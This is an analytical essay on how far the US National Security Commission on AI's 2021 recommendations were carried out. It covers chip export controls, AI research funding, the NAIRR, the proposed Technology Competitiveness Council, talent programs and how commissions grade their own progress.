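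The restriction on EUV machines did not come from the Commission. According to an endnote in Chapter 14, Washington had already pressed the Dutch in 2019 to block a sale to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. There is a stronger case that the Commission influenced the restriction on immersion machines. It publicly asked for a three-country policy two years before there was one, and one of its members, Jason Matheny, joined the White House in 2021 to work on technology and national security. However, the Commission took much of its technical argument from a January 2021 paper by Saif Khan of Georgetown University, which officials could read for themselves.

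By late 2026 the debate had shifted to rented computing power. A company in China can use chips in a Malaysian data center without importing any, and the Chapter 14 proposal on chip sales does not cover this. A new Commerce rule took effect on 19 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the rule tightens control of sales to third-party data centers abroad and requires licenses for five more countries. Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), quoting the Wall Street Journal, names them as Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former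 chief executive, Jensen Huang, which is a more immediate cause than the commission's 2021 report.

Policy on direct sales to China has loosened since 2022. The United States now allows Nvidia's H200 chips into China case by case, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China in* (2026), a report on the coming defense act. The proposed AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of the next generation, Blackwell, for at least 18 months. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relays Politico's report that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee now supports adding a group of chip bills to the year-end package. Congress had not enacted them by 4 December.

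The Commission's certificates and quarterly reports made little sense while Commerce was refusing nearly all sales of the top chips. They are more relevant now that Commerce approves some sales, although it already learns from license applications who is buying the chips and how many.

The Commission's doubts about controlling anything other than hardware have held up fairly well. In January 2025, Commerce issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which tried to control chip sales to most of the world and the weights of the most advanced closed models, the numbers a model learns in training. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, reports its formal repeal. The rule was not an exact test of the Commission's view, because weights are easier to keep secret than algorithms. It also ended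 before anyone could learn whether it would have worked.

### The lists due in December 2021

Commerce missed the Commission's deadline of 31 December 2021 for proposing its lists of "emerging" and "foundational" technologies, and in May 2022 it said it would stop distinguishing between the two. It now calls them all "Section 1758 technologies", after the section of the 2018 export-control law that requires it to identify them, and adds them to its export controls a few at a time. In August 2022, for example, it added two semiconductor materials, software for designing a new type of transistor and a technology for engines.

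The Commission somewhat overstated Commerce's earlier failure to identify any such technology. Its own endnote cites a law firm's October 2020 article about new controls on emerging technologies, and by then Commerce had controlled several items, mostly ones already agreed with other countries. But Commerce had not produced the broad list that Congress and the Commission expected, and it still adds items one at a time. Each addition also extends the duty to report foreign investments, so that duty has grown slowly too.

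### Thirty-two billion dollars for AI research

The Chapter 11 Blueprint, *Accelerating AI Innovation*, asks Congress to double non-defense spending on AI research every year until it reaches $32 billion in fiscal 2026. Its table starts at $2 billion in 2022, followed by $4 billion, $8 billion and $16 billion. In the text, the doubling starts from $1 billion in fiscal 2020, which would bring annual spending to $4 billion in 2022 and $64 billion in 2026, twice the table's figures.

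Spending came close to the Commission's target only in fiscal 2022, when federal agencies reported about $1.7 billion of non-defense AI research against a target of $2 billion. In 2023 they reported about $1.8 billion, less than half of that year's target. Later totals depend on what agencies count as AI, but no reasonable definition would bring the 2026 figure near the $32 billion target. The entire budget of the National Science Foundation, which pays for much of the country's academic computer science, is about $9 billion a year.

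The Commission wanted the money because professors were leaving for industry, taking potential teachers of the next generation with them, and because companies neglected some kinds of research. Fellowships and long grants would have addressed the first problem, but universities may not have found enough good projects for a budget that doubled every year. Appendix E says that funding for chip research should rise as "absorptive capacity increases", but it sets no such condition for AI research, where funding rises much faster.

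The Commission listed areas of AI research that it considered neglected. There is still a good case for spending public money on some of them, including methods for testing AI systems, protecting privacy and assessing risk. The case is weaker for work "toward more general AI", including common sense and the ability to carry learning from one task to another, because private companies have since spent far more on it than the Commission wanted the government to spend.

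A smaller request, for more AI research institutes, came closer to being met. NSF had founded seven in 2020 and planned eight more. The Commission wanted another 30, at $20 million each over five years, for a total of 45. By mid-2023 there were 25. This is weak evidence of the Commission's influence, because the program was NSF's own and was growing before the Commission recommended expanding it.

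### A foundation or a directorate

The Commission wanted a new agency, the National Technology Foundation, to spend much of the money. It would have been independent of NSF and would have turned scientific results into working technology in eight fields, from AI and biotechnology to energy. A board appointed by the President would have set its direction. One unit would have copied DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, by giving individual managers the freedom to back risky projects. Its budget was to rise from $1 billion in fiscal 2022 to $20 billion in fiscal 2026. Some of this overlaps with the $32 billion for AI, because the Commission names the foundation among the agencies that would receive that money.

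Congress did not create the foundation, but in March 2022 NSF opened a Directorate for Technology, Innovation and Partnerships with a similar purpose. Congress wrote the directorate into law that August in the CHIPS and Science Act. The directorate also supports regional technology clusters, another idea in the Commission's plan. But it is part of NSF and competes with the older directorates for the same appropriation. The Commission had specifically said its foundation should not take money from NSF. Congress authorized $20 billion for the directorate over five years, the amount the Commission wanted for its foundation in 2026 alone. Congress has appropriated well under $1 billion a year.

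The directorate also has origins in the Endless Frontier Act, which Senators Charles Schumer and Todd Young introduced in May 2020. The bill would have added a technology directorate to NSF and given it $100 billion over five years. Congress adopted a reduced form of that idea. Counting the directorate as a smaller version of the Commission's proposed foundation would be generous, because the Commission had argued for a separate agency when the senators' alternative was already available.

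### The National AI Research Resource

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) was meant to give academics computing power and data that only large companies could afford. The task force that Congress created in the 2021 defense act began work in June 2021 and reported in January 2023 that the full system would cost $2.6 billion over six years. That is about $430 million a year, more than fourteen times the $30 million in Appendix E to carry out the plan.

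Congress did not supply the $2.6 billion. President Biden ordered a pilot in an executive order of October 2023, and NSF opened it in January 2024 with other agencies and about two dozen companies and nonprofits. The partners contributed computing time, cloud credits, models and data. They included Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose executives had sat on the Commission that promoted the project. Donating is not an obvious way to profit, though it does introduce researchers to the donor's products.

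The NAIRR pilot was due to last two years. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 but kept the pilot, and his administration's AI plan of July 2025 supported building on it. NSF then invited bids to run a permanent operations center, offering up to $35 million over five years. The CREATE AI Act, a bill to establish the NAIRR permanently in law, had still not passed at the end of 2025. At the start of 2026, the NAIRR was therefore operating, with the center still planned, but it depended on NSF's annual budget and voluntary support from its partners.

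## The proposals that stalled, and who kept count

Export controls, research grants and chip subsidies belong to different agencies, and the Commission wanted one White House body, the Technology Competitiveness Council, to set priorities among them. The Chapter 9 Blueprint, *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, includes a complete six-page draft executive order that a president could have signed to create the Council.

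### The Technology Competitiveness Council

The order names sixteen members: the Vice President as chair, seven department heads, the budget director, the trade representative, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs and five of the President's assistants. One of the five, the Assistant to the President for Technology Competitiveness, would hold a new position and run the staff. Every year the Council would send the President a National Technology Strategy comparing American industries with their rivals, setting priorities for research money and recommending export controls and talent programs. The *Funding Recommendation Table* puts the cost at $2 million a year, which might pay for ten people.

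The Council was also supposed to "synchronize budgets and strategies" across the government, but the order gave it almost no power to do so. The Council would have to consult the budget office, which would keep all its functions, and it could not interfere with agencies' existing lines of authority. Such a council depends heavily on how much time and influence the Vice President gives it.

Other White House offices still stood to lose influence. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises the President on technology and coordinates research across agencies through the National Science and Technology Council. Under the order, the President's science adviser would have been one of the new council's sixteen members, and a different assistant would have run the staff that wrote the technology strategy. The National Security Council and the National Economic Council would also have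 had to share their work on technology. The Commission included a clause protecting the National Security Council's responsibilities, but none protecting OSTP's.

No president signed the order, and its supporters in Congress tried to turn it into law. After Senator Bennet's amendment of May 2021, four House members led by Don Bacon, a Nebraska Republican, introduced *H. R. 8027* (2022). Albon (2022), in *Lawmakers propose technology competitiveness council to champion US innovation*, describes the bill as a response to the Final Report. Most of the bill repeats the draft order nearly word for word, but the drafters dropped the outside advisory committee and the clause on existing lines of authority. In one place they call the new body the "National Technology Council", presumably by mistake.

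AIP's *To establish within the Executive Office of the President a Technology Competitiveness* lists only one action for the bill, its introduction. In July 2022 Bacon tried again with the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 117-54* (2022), which would have added the Council to the next defense act. A year later the Commission's former leaders were still asking for the Council, so that attempt had not worked either.

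The bill had gone to the House science committee, whose two senior members, Eddie Bernice Johnson and Frank Lucas, already had a different plan. According to ExecutiveGov's *House Representatives Introduce Bill to Establish National S&T Strategy*, they had joined two colleagues in 2021 to propose that OSTP and its committee of agencies write a national strategy every four years. Congress put a version of that plan into the CHIPS and Science Act, which gave the strategy to OSTP, the office that the Council would have displaced.

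Even a law might not have produced a council. In 2007 Congress required the President to create a President's Council on Innovation and Competitiveness, whose duties included advising on research spending and tracking whether agencies carried out its recommendations. In April 2008, according to a memorandum reproduced by CustomsMobile, President George W. Bush gave those duties to an existing committee under OSTP. According to PolicyRisk's summary, the requirement was still in the U.S. Code in April 2026.

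Senators Bennet, Sasse and Warner settled for a more limited proposal in *The American Technology Leadership Act*. It would create an Office of Global Competition Analysis to study how the United States compared with China in important technologies. The office would have no coordinating role, and OSTP and the two White House councils would jointly choose its projects, so none of them would lose much authority. The Washington Times (2023) reported that three senators proposed a similar office in June 2023.

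President Biden came closest to an equivalent when he created a White House AI Council in the 2023 executive order that launched the NAIRR pilot. His deputy chief of staff for policy chaired the council, which included much of the cabinet. It lost its legal basis when President Trump revoked the order. Trump assigned his own AI plan to his science adviser, his national security adviser and a special adviser for AI and cryptocurrency. Both arrangements dealt only with AI rather than technology as a whole, and neither put the Vice President in charge.

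### The academy and the reserve corps

NSCAI's *Technical Talent in Government* calls the shortage of technical staff the greatest obstacle to being AI-ready by 2025. The Commission's most ambitious remedy was the United States Digital Service Academy, an accredited university for civilians modeled on the military academies. Students would get a free degree and owe the government five years of work. Federal News Network reported that they would take internships and go through security clearance while they studied, then start work at GS-7, a junior grade on the federal pay scale.

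The Academy could not have helped meet the 2025 goal. Even if Congress had provided the $40 million in start-up money immediately and the first students had arrived in the fall of 2022, they would not have graduated until 2026.

The Commission had support in Congress, including from Senator Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, who spoke up for its plans at an event covered in The Well News' *NSCAI Urges Creation of US Digital Service Academy, Digital Reserve Corps*. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand asked the Government Accountability Office to find out what federal technology officials thought. GAO's *Digital Services* (2021) reports on a roundtable that October. The participants thought an academy could help, and one said their agency had more than 2,000 openings for people with digital skills. But most of the problems they described start after graduation:

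- Agencies at their staffing limits could not hire the graduates, even with bigger budgets.
- Hiring was slow. One participant gave an average of nine months, and a recent appointment to a leadership job had taken 19.
- Pay was too low to compete with industry. Two participants said digital staff started no lower than GS-9, which is already above the grade the Commission had in mind.
- One agency hired AI specialists before it had projects or equipment for them, and most of them left.

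Participants also thought a master's program might suit the agencies better than an undergraduate one. MeriTalk reported that Mignon Clyburn, one of the commissioners, had told a House panel in 2020 that existing programs would not bring in enough people. That may well be true, but the Academy would have sent its graduates into the same hiring system. An article in War on the Rocks calls the Academy an excellent idea but warns that it could become insular and judge its success by measures of its own choosing.

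Congress chose scholarships instead of a campus. In the defense act for fiscal 2023, it authorized a Cyber and Digital Service Academy at the Pentagon, which would pay for up to five years of study at ordinary universities in return for the same number of years in a civilian defense job. IEEE-USA InSight traces the idea to the Commission and reports that sponsors hoped for up to 500 graduates a year. GAO only summarized what the participants thought of the concept, though the article says GAO "endorsed" it. The Pentagon later gave the name Cyber Service Academy to a scholarship program it already ran. That program also funds degrees in return for service, but only for one department and with a narrower focus on cybersecurity.

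The National Reserve Digital Corps was meant for people who already had careers. Members would work for the government as advisers, teachers or developers for at least 38 days a year, the traditional commitment of a military reservist (one weekend a month and two weeks a year). The Commission wanted members to sign up for five years, according to MeriTalk, and estimated the cost at $16 million a year. Bennet's amendment on the corps got no further than his others, and a House bill by Tony Gonzales and Robin Kelly did not create it either.

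The Commission conceded that part-timers cannot replace full-time staff. A reserve is also open to the conflict-of-interest objection that critics made to the Commission itself, because many reservists would work the rest of the year for companies that sell to the government.

Two later programs have similar names or aims. The US Digital Corps began with 30 fellows at five agencies, according to ITPro's *White House launches tech fellowship program to tackle key issues*. The fellows are early in their careers and work full-time for two years. The US Tech Force, which the government's personnel office announced in December 2025, also recruits mostly young engineers for a year or two. The Jackpot's *Trump's Tech Force Treads Familiar Ground for Former Government Tech Leaders* lists xAI, Meta and Microsoft among the program's corporate partners, some of which will lend managers.

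LawAI's *US Tech Force* calls the program's planned scale remarkable. For comparison, the Digital Corps had 70 fellows in its 2024 cohort, and Biden's AI Talent Surge hired about 250 people in a year. These programs may be good ideas, and they are much quicker to start than a university. But neither the Digital Corps nor the Tech Force pays for a degree or lets an experienced engineer serve part-time, so neither should count as the Academy or the Reserve Corps.

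### Schools and green cards

The Commission also wanted to increase the number of technical people in the country. NSCAI's *The Talent Competition* (2021), the Chapter 10 Blueprint, asks for a second National Defense Education Act. Congress passed the first in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. Of the one-time $8.2 billion, $7.2 billion would pay for 25,000 undergraduate scholarships, 5,000 doctoral fellowships and 500 postdoctoral jobs over five years. That leaves about $1 billion for teachers, after-school programs and summer schools. Congress did not pass it, and in 2024 the National Academies were still asking for a law modeled on the 1958 act. (The Commission also wanted statistics in every middle school, which is up to the states.)

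On immigration, the Commission wanted a green card for every foreign student who earned a doctorate in science or engineering at an American university, had a job offer in the field and posed no security risk. It also wanted to double the number of employment-based green cards from 140,000 to 280,000, which took one line of draft law. It argued that workers waiting for a green card cannot easily change employers or bargain for better pay. The case for starting with students is still strong. Neufeld (2026) told Congress in March that more than 70 percent of the immigrants who founded top American AI start-ups had first come on student visas.

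Congress set the limit of 140,000 employment-based green cards a year in 1990, and it was still in place when NFAP's *US Immigration Policy and the Competition with China* came out in December 2023. The limit includes workers' families, so fewer than half the cards go to workers.

The Commission had more success with proposals that an agency could carry out on its own. It had asked the immigration service to explain more clearly who qualifies for the O-1, a visa with no annual cap for people of "extraordinary" ability. In January 2022 the service issued guidance on applicants in science and technology. The Commission had also wanted a lower threshold for qualifying, which would have required a new regulation.

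### Talking to China

The Chapter 9 Blueprint proposes two sets of talks with China. The State Department would lead a Comprehensive Science and Technology Dialogue on AI, biotechnology and other fields. There the two countries would look for joint projects on problems such as climate change and disease, and raise complaints over issues such as data and intellectual property. A Strategic Security Dialogue would cover military AI, including how each side tests and uses autonomous weapons. The Commission wanted to keep the two apart so that a dispute over trade or patents would not interrupt talks about avoiding a war. It admitted that China had resisted the security talks for nearly a decade.

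After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. These plans differ from both of the Commission's proposals. The Commission's technology dialogue included AI as one subject among several and focused largely on using technology to address shared problems, whereas the new dialogue is about AI itself. The incident channel resembles the practical measures the Commission had in mind for the security dialogue, but an AI incident need not be military. American and Chinese officials had also met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI, and AI had changed enormously since 2021, so the governments had many reasons to talk apart from the Blueprint.

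### SCSP and the missing list

When the Commission closed in October 2021, Schmidt and its executive director, Ylli Bajraktari, founded the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP). Schmidt family money funds it, and Bajraktari runs it. Some of the Commission's staff joined them, and SCSP's *Who We Are* lists a chief of staff who used to be responsible for the Commission's compliance with the open-meetings law. The *Response to the Office of Management and Budget's Proposed Rule*, from July 2026, still described SCSP's work as building on the Commission's.

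SCSP does not appear to have published a list of what became of each recommendation, though it would be the obvious place to look for one. Its first big report, *Mid-Decade Challenges to National Competitiveness* (2022), sets an agenda for improving the American position by 2025, and *Vision for Competitiveness* (2024) builds on it. SCSP also uses a "Tech Scorecard" to compare the United States with China in different technologies.

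Schmidt gave the closest thing to a count. At a June 2023 event transcribed in FDD's *Thinking Forward After the NSCAI and CSC* (2023), he said that most commissions fail because people admire the report and do nothing, so his had written bills for Congress. He said "something like two-thirds" of that text was now in the defense acts, but he didn't list which parts.

Even if the figure is roughly right, it may be a poor measure of how much of the plan was carried out. It covers only the proposals for which the Commission drafted a bill, and it presumably counts the steering committee, which Congress made optional, as a success. It may also give a small proposal, such as a day off for finishing an online course, the same weight as the Council. In 2021 Bajraktari himself distinguished the "low-hanging fruit" that the Commission hoped to get into the next defense act from the "big moves", according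 to Defense Daily. At the same event in 2023, Schmidt said that immigration still needed reform and that giving someone at the Vice President's level responsibility for AI was "not yet a solved problem".

Later that year, Bajraktari told senators in *Written Statement of Yll Bajraktari* that Congress had passed "many" of the Commission's legislative recommendations. He then asked for the Council, the $32 billion for AI research and the NAIRR, three of the largest things the Commission had wanted. He also asked for more H-1B visas, which are temporary visas for skilled workers, but the Commission had preferred to issue more green cards so that companies would rely less on H-1Bs.

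Schmidt described another kind of influence that no list of laws would include. He said former staff take government jobs and become "your emissaries" there, and he compared this to placing your own person in a company you hope will buy from you. He had just met one of these former staff members at the State Department.

### How the Solarium Commission's successor keeps score

Congress created the Cyberspace Solarium Commission to write a cybersecurity strategy. Like the AI commission, it drafted bills and continued as a private project after it closed, but its successor publishes a grade for every recommendation. In the 2021 defense act, Congress told the Solarium Commission to review its own progress each year. For the AI commission's plan, Congress required reports only from the Pentagon, under Section 247.

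Ma (2025), in *2025 Annual Report on Implementation*, grades the original 82 recommendations in five categories.

| Category | What it means | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implemented | Congress passed it, the President ordered it, or the government took other definite action | 47.6% | 35.4% |
| Nearing implementation | It has a clear path to approval, or is partly in place | 31.7% | 34.1% |
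| On track | Congress or officials are considering it, or there are signs of progress | 12.2% | 17.1% |
| Progress limited | Nobody has rejected it, but nobody is acting on it | 7.3% | 11.0% |
| Significant barriers | It is unlikely to move soon, but a crisis could revive it | 1.2% | 2.4% |

The share of recommendations fully implemented had risen every year from 22 percent in 2021, but then the number fell from 39 to 29 in a single year. By the table's definition, such a drop should be rare, since a law stays passed unless Congress repeals it. Ma attributes the drop mostly to what happened to programs after they were created. The government had cut the budget and staff of its main cybersecurity agency and broken up the State Department's cyber bureau. The intelligence director had announced the closure of a center that the Solarium Commission had wanted to strengthen. So the grades also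 measure whether a reform still works, which makes them more useful than the definition suggests.

Proposals can qualify for the middle categories with little progress. An idea can be "on track" if someone is merely considering it, so the Technology Competitiveness Council would have qualified in June 2022, when Bacon introduced his bill. The Digital Service Academy might have counted as "nearing implementation" because of the Pentagon's scholarships, although nobody was planning to build the university. There is no category for a proposal that Congress has considered and rejected.

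People who grade their own plan have an interest in high grades, which make them look influential. They may also have an interest in low ones, because unfinished work is a reason to keep the project going, and Ma's report opens with five new requests to the President and Congress. The Future of Defense Task Force (2023), a group of House members, graded itself more loosely. It counted 14 of its 55 recommendations as "fully or nearly fully" implemented, a label that combines two of the Solarium categories.

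Self-grading is less of a problem here because Ma explains each grade, so readers can disagree with any of them. Readers can also check the totals. The 2025 review covered 116 recommendations, including some from later papers. According to the text, more than three-quarters were implemented or nearly so, but the report's chart shows at most 79, or 68 percent.
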